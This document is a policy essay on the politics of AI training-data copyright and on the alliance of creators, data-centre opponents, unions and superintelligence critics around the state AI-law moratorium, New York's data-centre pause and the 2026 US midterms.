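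SAG-AFTRA and music industry groups joined the opposition to the moratorium, and they had a well-placed ally in Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. In late June she agreed on a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate. It would have shortened the ban to five years and made exceptions for laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But the exceptions didn't apply if a law placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and companies could have disputed the meaning of that phrase for most of the five years. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, and on 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

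Artists can't claim most of the credit for defeating the ban. State attorneys general, Republican governors and child-safety groups also opposed it, and many of them had little concern for singers. But artists helped show senators from both parties that a ban on "AI laws" would remove rules their own voters liked.

After that, supporters of pre-emption began to mention creators explicitly. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and his advisers to draft a national framework in which "copyrights are respected". David Sacks, his adviser on AI, promised to address "four Cs": child safety, communities, creators and censorship. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations with a section on supporting creators. It favoured a federal law against unauthorised digital replicas and suggested that Congress consider letting copyright owners negotiate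 collectively with AI companies.

Being on the list protects creators less than it seems to. Sacks pointed out that copyright is already federal law, so pre-empting state laws wouldn't affect it. The protections at risk are state laws on replicas and training disclosure, and it is unclear from a promise to respect "creators" which of those would survive. Even the NO FAKES Act, which many artists' groups support, would override some state laws on replicas. In its recommendations, the White House also said that the administration believed training on copyrighted works was legal, though it was content to let the courts decide. A few months later, the Justice Department was arguing for OpenAI and Microsoft in court.

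### The developers' case

Developers have three main arguments against a duty to get permission. The first is that training a good model takes a huge variety of text and pictures, and almost all of it is under copyright because copyright lasts so long. A chatbot trained only on out-of-copyright books would have little information about modern medicine and would produce old-fashioned prose. OpenAI told a House of Lords committee in the winter of 2023 that it would be "impossible" to train today's leading models without copyrighted material.

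The second argument is that licensing at this scale can't work. Sag's brief calls it impossible, and a rough calculation suggests why. A 100,000-word novel comes to about 130,000 tokens, so ten trillion tokens of training text equals roughly 77 million novels. In 2024 HarperCollins offered to license some of its books for AI training at $5,000 a title, split between author and publisher. At that rate the whole collection would cost about $385 billion. A forum post would cost far less to license, but finding its owner might cost more than the post was worth. Only the richest companies could try, so a strict rule might also leave a few large companies in control of AI.

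This argument is strong for the open web but weak for catalogues with known owners, because AI companies already have deals with publishers and record labels. In the OpenAI case, the talent agency CAA and the Human Consent Foundation filed a brief arguing that training licences are workable. Sag argues that such deals don't prove a company needed permission, since it may pay for convenient access or to avoid a lawsuit. The reasoning on both sides is partly circular, because the size of the licensing market that unlicensed copying could harm depends on whether the law requires licences.

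The third argument is competition with China. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could use data freely and American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". The risk is real, because models trained abroad can serve customers everywhere. A rule that only moved training to another country would do little for artists.

The national security argument for fair use often relies on the breadth of the word "AI". Ross, the maker of a legal search tool, told the appeals court that fair use in training was "paramount" to national security because the government relies on AI models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). The government's need for capable general-purpose models is a reason to let their developers have data, but a poor reason to excuse a company that copied a rival's headnotes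 or one that trains a song generator on other people's songs. Congress could instead make an exception for the models the government needs, or pay for the licences itself.

### Did it help to call it theft?

Campaigners' favourite word has been "theft", from the silent album and "Stealing Isn't Innovation" to the Australian petition "Not theirs to take", described in The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026). The word is simple and makes an obscure copyright exception sound outrageous, so ministers had to answer the charge that they wanted to legalise stealing. Albanese used it himself, which made his government's later proposals much harder to defend. The word probably helped to stop laws, though nobody can separate its effect from that of Elton John and Paul McCartney's support.

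It has been less useful for winning new ones. In 1985 the US Supreme Court distinguished copying a work from stealing it, overturning a man's conviction for transporting stolen goods because the goods were bootleg Elvis Presley records. The accusation of theft best fitted Anthropic's downloading of pirated books, and authors won their money over those downloads. But a company accused of theft can answer by buying a copy, as Anthropic had done with millions of printed books, and Alsup accepted that answer.

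The word "theft" also directs attention to whoever owns the work. If the offence is taking property, the remedy is to pay the owner, who may be a publisher, film studio or record label. Half of a typical Anthropic payment goes to the publisher, and session musicians are suing labels for a share of the money from AI licences. A concept artist who drew for a studio for 20 years usually owns none of those drawings, so she could lose her job to a model trained only on licensed work without anything being stolen from her.

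Market dilution would suit her situation better because it concerns a model's effect on people's livelihoods, but as a copyright claim it also belongs to the copyright owner. The replica laws avoid the ownership problem. They protect an actor's face and voice even when the studio owns the film, and their supporters could argue for them on the grounds of consent and impersonation, without having to persuade anyone that training is theft.

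## Do opponents of generative AI, data centres and superintelligence want the same rules?

On 3 November 2026, voters in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 people, recalled their mayor and two city commissioners. All three had backed a $1 billion data centre that Meta plans to build there, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some of the artists leaving Instagram that autumn were angry with the same company. But Meta could address either group's complaint without addressing the other's, by promising never to scrape artists' websites or by building the data centre somewhere else.

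People who say they oppose AI may worry about their electricity bills, their jobs, what chatbots do to their children, the copying of their work, or machines that nobody can control. They often blame the same few companies, and many of them have begun to campaign together.

### Who has joined whom

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about catastrophic risks from AI, has done much of the organising. In March 2026 it announced a set of principles for what it called an emerging "pro-human movement" (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, a parents' group called Parents RISE!, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and Pause AI, which wants to halt work on the most powerful systems. The declaration contains 34 principles,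 according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), so a signature doesn't show which of them an organisation would fight for.

On 15 September several hundred people attended the Pro-Human Assembly, which the institute hosted in Washington. Combs (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser to join AI event in Washington*, lists Democrats, Republicans, labour leaders and Hollywood actors among the expected participants. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, adds Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic.

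The best-known speakers were Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Trump's first term. Both wanted to slow AI down, but by different means. Sanders warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs, and he urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bannon wanted Trump to act without waiting for Congress and to cut China off from American-made chips. Cutting off chips might make China less willing to sign a treaty, though Bannon's supporters could argue that the pressure would push China to negotiate.

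Performers had joined the campaign against superintelligence a year earlier. In October 2025 the institute published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Bannon, the actors Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Stephen Fry, and the musician will.i.am.

Gordon-Levitt had argued in *The Washington Post* in 2023 that AI companies should pay the people whose work they train on, but the letter doesn't include that demand. In a comment published with his signature, he complained about AI that imitates people, grooms children and turns everyone into "slop junkies", and said this was what technology companies meant by superintelligence. In the letter, the word means AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and banning that would leave the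 products he complained about on the market.

Local alliances tend to have a clearer aim, which members can share without agreeing about AI. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, describes conservative ranchers and farmers working with left-leaning environmental groups because both worry about water, pollution and the loss of farmland. In New Mexico, an environmental group challenged permits for wells that would supply a huge data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. A Republican candidate for the county commission, a water rights lawyer from a pecan-farming family, says farmers and ranchers there are worried about their water too.

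### A model trained only on licensed work

Suppose a developer builds a large general-purpose model entirely from licensed works, paying every writer and illustrator whose work it uses. It trains and runs the model in a new data centre in rural Texas.

If a model is trained only on licensed work, an illustrator can no longer complain that the developer took hers without asking, but she may still lose clients to the model, perhaps more than before. Some freelancers in Jiang and colleagues' survey had clients who avoided AI partly because of copyright worries, and full licensing would remove that reason to keep hiring people.

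The data centre's neighbours might benefit slightly if the developer could license only half as much text. By the $6ND$ estimate used earlier, training a model of the same size would then take about half the computation. But the developer could cancel that saving by training on the same text twice, and answering millions of users' questions would take as much electricity as before.

If AI companies had to license their training data, a customer service worker would still face a chatbot that can do her job, and a parent would still have to worry about what it tells a teenager. The rule also wouldn't reassure someone who fears losing control of AI, because a model can learn to break into computers from licensed textbooks.

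The other groups' preferred rules leave gaps too:

| Rule | Illustrator | Data centre's neighbour | Customer service worker | Person who fears losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers license all training data | Gets consent and pay, but may lose clients | Little change | No change | At most a delay |
| Limits on data centres' sites, power and water | No change | Gets what he wants | Little change | At most a delay |
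| Limits on replacing staff with AI | Helps if she is an employee | No change | Gets what she wants | No change |
| Halt to the most advanced models | Today's image generators stay on sale | Fewer new data centres | Today's chatbots stay on sale | Gets what he wants, if other countries join |

Data centres' neighbours and people who fear superintelligence have the most interests in common, because training more powerful models takes so much computation. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity. Restrictions there could cause a real delay, but companies can build in other states or abroad.

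### New York's pause

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to pause new hyperscale, or very large, data centres. For up to a year, the state will not issue environmental permits for new or expanded sites that can draw at least 50 megawatts, unless the application was already complete. Her reasons, quoted in Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation*, include concerns about the power grid, noise, land, water and higher electricity bills. These are the complaints of people who live near data centres, and the order does not address training data or layoffs.

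MeriTalk SLG reports that the order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. A biomedical data centre can use as much electricity as one that runs a chatbot, so Hochul was considering what the computers are for as well as how much they consume. The research exemption makes sense if the worry is electricity bills and the benefits are worth the cost, but less sense if the worry is superintelligence, because a dangerous system may first appear in a research laboratory.

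The state legislature had passed its own moratorium in June by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Environmental campaigners preferred that broader bill. The advocacy group Food & Water Watch welcomed Hochul's order but had originally asked for a three-year moratorium. New York is also a small market. It and New Jersey together had 657 megawatts of data centres in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia.

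The pause divided organised labour. Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, the United Association, said a moratorium "kills good-paying union jobs". Building workers' unions have gained members from the construction boom, and Levy describes them answering residents' complaints at council meetings. The United Association belongs to the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, whose Tech Institute signed the Pro-Human declaration.

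Even union leaders who attack the industry don't usually ask for a halt. In April several joined Sanders to denounce "AI oligarchs", but they called for an equitable rollout that puts workers in charge (Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026)). That month a letter to Congress posted by the Consumer Federation of America (2026) called for labour protections and backed bills on workplace surveillance and better employment data. Those demands assume that employers will keep adopting AI.

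### The November elections

Voters sided against data centres in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures that Stanciuc counted across ten states. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. In *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026) later counted 44 of 47 and calculated that 77% of 265,967 votes were for restrictions. They were writing for an outlet that campaigns against the data centre boom.

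These results are better evidence than most polls because people were voting on actual rules. But such votes are often held where a data centre is planned or feared, and about 266,000 votes is a tiny fraction of the national total.

The statewide results are harder to interpret. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. But Ruddock cautions in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) that one issue rarely decides a statewide race, and voters were also angry about prices and the Trump administration. Democrats also won control of Congress, according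 to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026).

Some Republicans had also turned against data centres. In September, Greg Abbott, the Texas governor who lost to Hinojosa, had told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits. Republican candidates in at least five states took a tougher line on data centres, according to a report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published were "AI boosters" by Newsweek's own ratings. Newsweek doesn't compare them with the Republicans who kept their seats, so this doesn't show that they lost because of AI. On its scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, but the parties were close on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security.

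In an NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a data centre in their community, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The second question doesn't separate data centres from AI in general.

#### Money on both sides

AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. Another, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

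Their biggest fight was in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters rejected safety rules or that they would reward a candidate for writing them.

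Supporting AI safety can also conflict with opposing data centres. One of the sites under construction in Texas, a 6,400-megawatt project, is meant mostly for Anthropic. A voter could support Anthropic's position on safeguards and still want Hinojosa to stop the project.

### Does a broad message build majorities?

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a campaign television advertisement in Texas opened with someone typing "Why is my electric bill going up?" into a chatbot. In its petition, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the campaign group Ekō blames AI not only for higher energy bills but also for surveillance, addicted children, slop and propaganda, and warns that it could wipe people out.

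The case for this approach is that each group is too small to win alone. A senator can ignore a few thousand illustrators or one angry township, but it is harder to ignore both when the teachers' union and several churches join them. Representative Greg Casar, one of the sponsors of the bill to ban superintelligence, called the backlash against data centres the "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake".

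The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) appears to support this strategy. Of 1,004 likely voters, more than eight in ten wanted human oversight of AI and rejected "fast-and-loose" development. But the institute made them choose between pairs of opposing statements, and few people would choose the reckless option. A real bill also has costs, which its opponents can point out to voters.

The large majorities in November voted for specific rules. In Ohio, measures passed by more than 70% in towns such as Granville and Pataskala, according to an organiser Ruddock interviewed. Gallup found that half of respondents mentioned effects on resources, the leading reason for opposing a local data centre (The McDowell News' *Data center politics*). TechRadar's *Texas Republicans are straying from the party line on data centers* says opposition in Texas was mainly about local costs, "not an opposition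 to AI itself". If so, many of these voters may have little interest in licences for illustrators or a treaty on superintelligence.

#### The wrong remedy

A broad message also makes it easier for a politician to answer one complaint with the remedy for another. Under Trump's voluntary pledge, technology companies promise to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centres need. Twenty-three Republican governors and no Democrats had signed it, according to Straight Arrow News' *Data centers could define the midterms. Just look at Texas*. The pledge is a sensible response to complaints about electricity bills if companies keep it, but it would not address farmers' worries about their wells, let alone actors' worries about their voices.

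Democrats can do the same thing. The journalist Clara Ence Morse observed on PBS News that the candidates more likely to criticise "AI slop" had also led the push to restrict data centres. They may sincerely dislike both. But an artist who votes for such a candidate because of the slop could get a zoning law that restricts data centres and still see the same AI-generated pictures on her phone.

#### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out other harms?

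Luccioni and LaCroix worry in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. State legislators don't seem distracted either. By July 2026, they had filed more than 300 bills related to data centres, according to the law firm Linklaters. People can worry about both kinds of harm at once, but committee time is limited, so a debate about superintelligence could still take time that a licensing bill needed.

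People worried about advanced AI have a stronger reply, which is that some harms may be irreversible. A court can order a developer to pay a novelist years after it copied her book, but nobody may be able to undo the release of a system that people can't control, so the halt has to come first. Roll Call reported that Sanders has compared the possible consequences to the Chernobyl disaster or a global pandemic, so a person can accept this argument without expecting human extinction. The argument does depend on such a disaster being likely enough to matter, and an illustrator who has already lost her clients may reasonably want help with the harm that is certain.

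Opponents of superintelligence also deny that they are simply against AI. When the declaration appeared, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that AI had incredible opportunities to help people but was on a path to replace them. Many creative workers could agree with both points, but they would still need a separate rule on training data, because a company could scrap its plans for superintelligence and still sell an image generator.

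### Where the alliance comes apart

The coalition has been strongest when its members only had to endorse principles. The Alliance for Secure AI, for example, signed the Pro-Human declaration. But when Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill in September, the alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited them with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban.

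People use "pro-human" about as loosely as they use "AI". On the day of the assembly, more than 50 organisations launched a separate body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition. Its founders include Anthony Aguirre, who also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The coalition plans to design a "Pro-Human AI Stack" and create demand for better AI products, among other things. Pause AI is unlikely to object to safer products, but the coalition's plan to build AI differs from Pause AI's goal of halting it.

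Allies can seek different rules if they support one another's. Sanders has kept the issues in separate bills. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause data centre construction nationwide (Axios' *These states don't want data centers in their backyards* (2026)), six months before the superintelligence bill. An environmental group can back the first without taking a view on the second. Neither bill has become law.

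Judged by votes, the alliance holds where its members want the same thing, as ranchers and environmentalists do about water. It splits when a rule would hurt some of them, as New York's pause did the pipefitters. Creative workers have gained the least from it so far. SAG-AFTRA has publicly supported the movement, but none of the rules discussed here (the data centre measures, New York's pause and a ban on superintelligence) would require developers to ask illustrators before training on their pictures.
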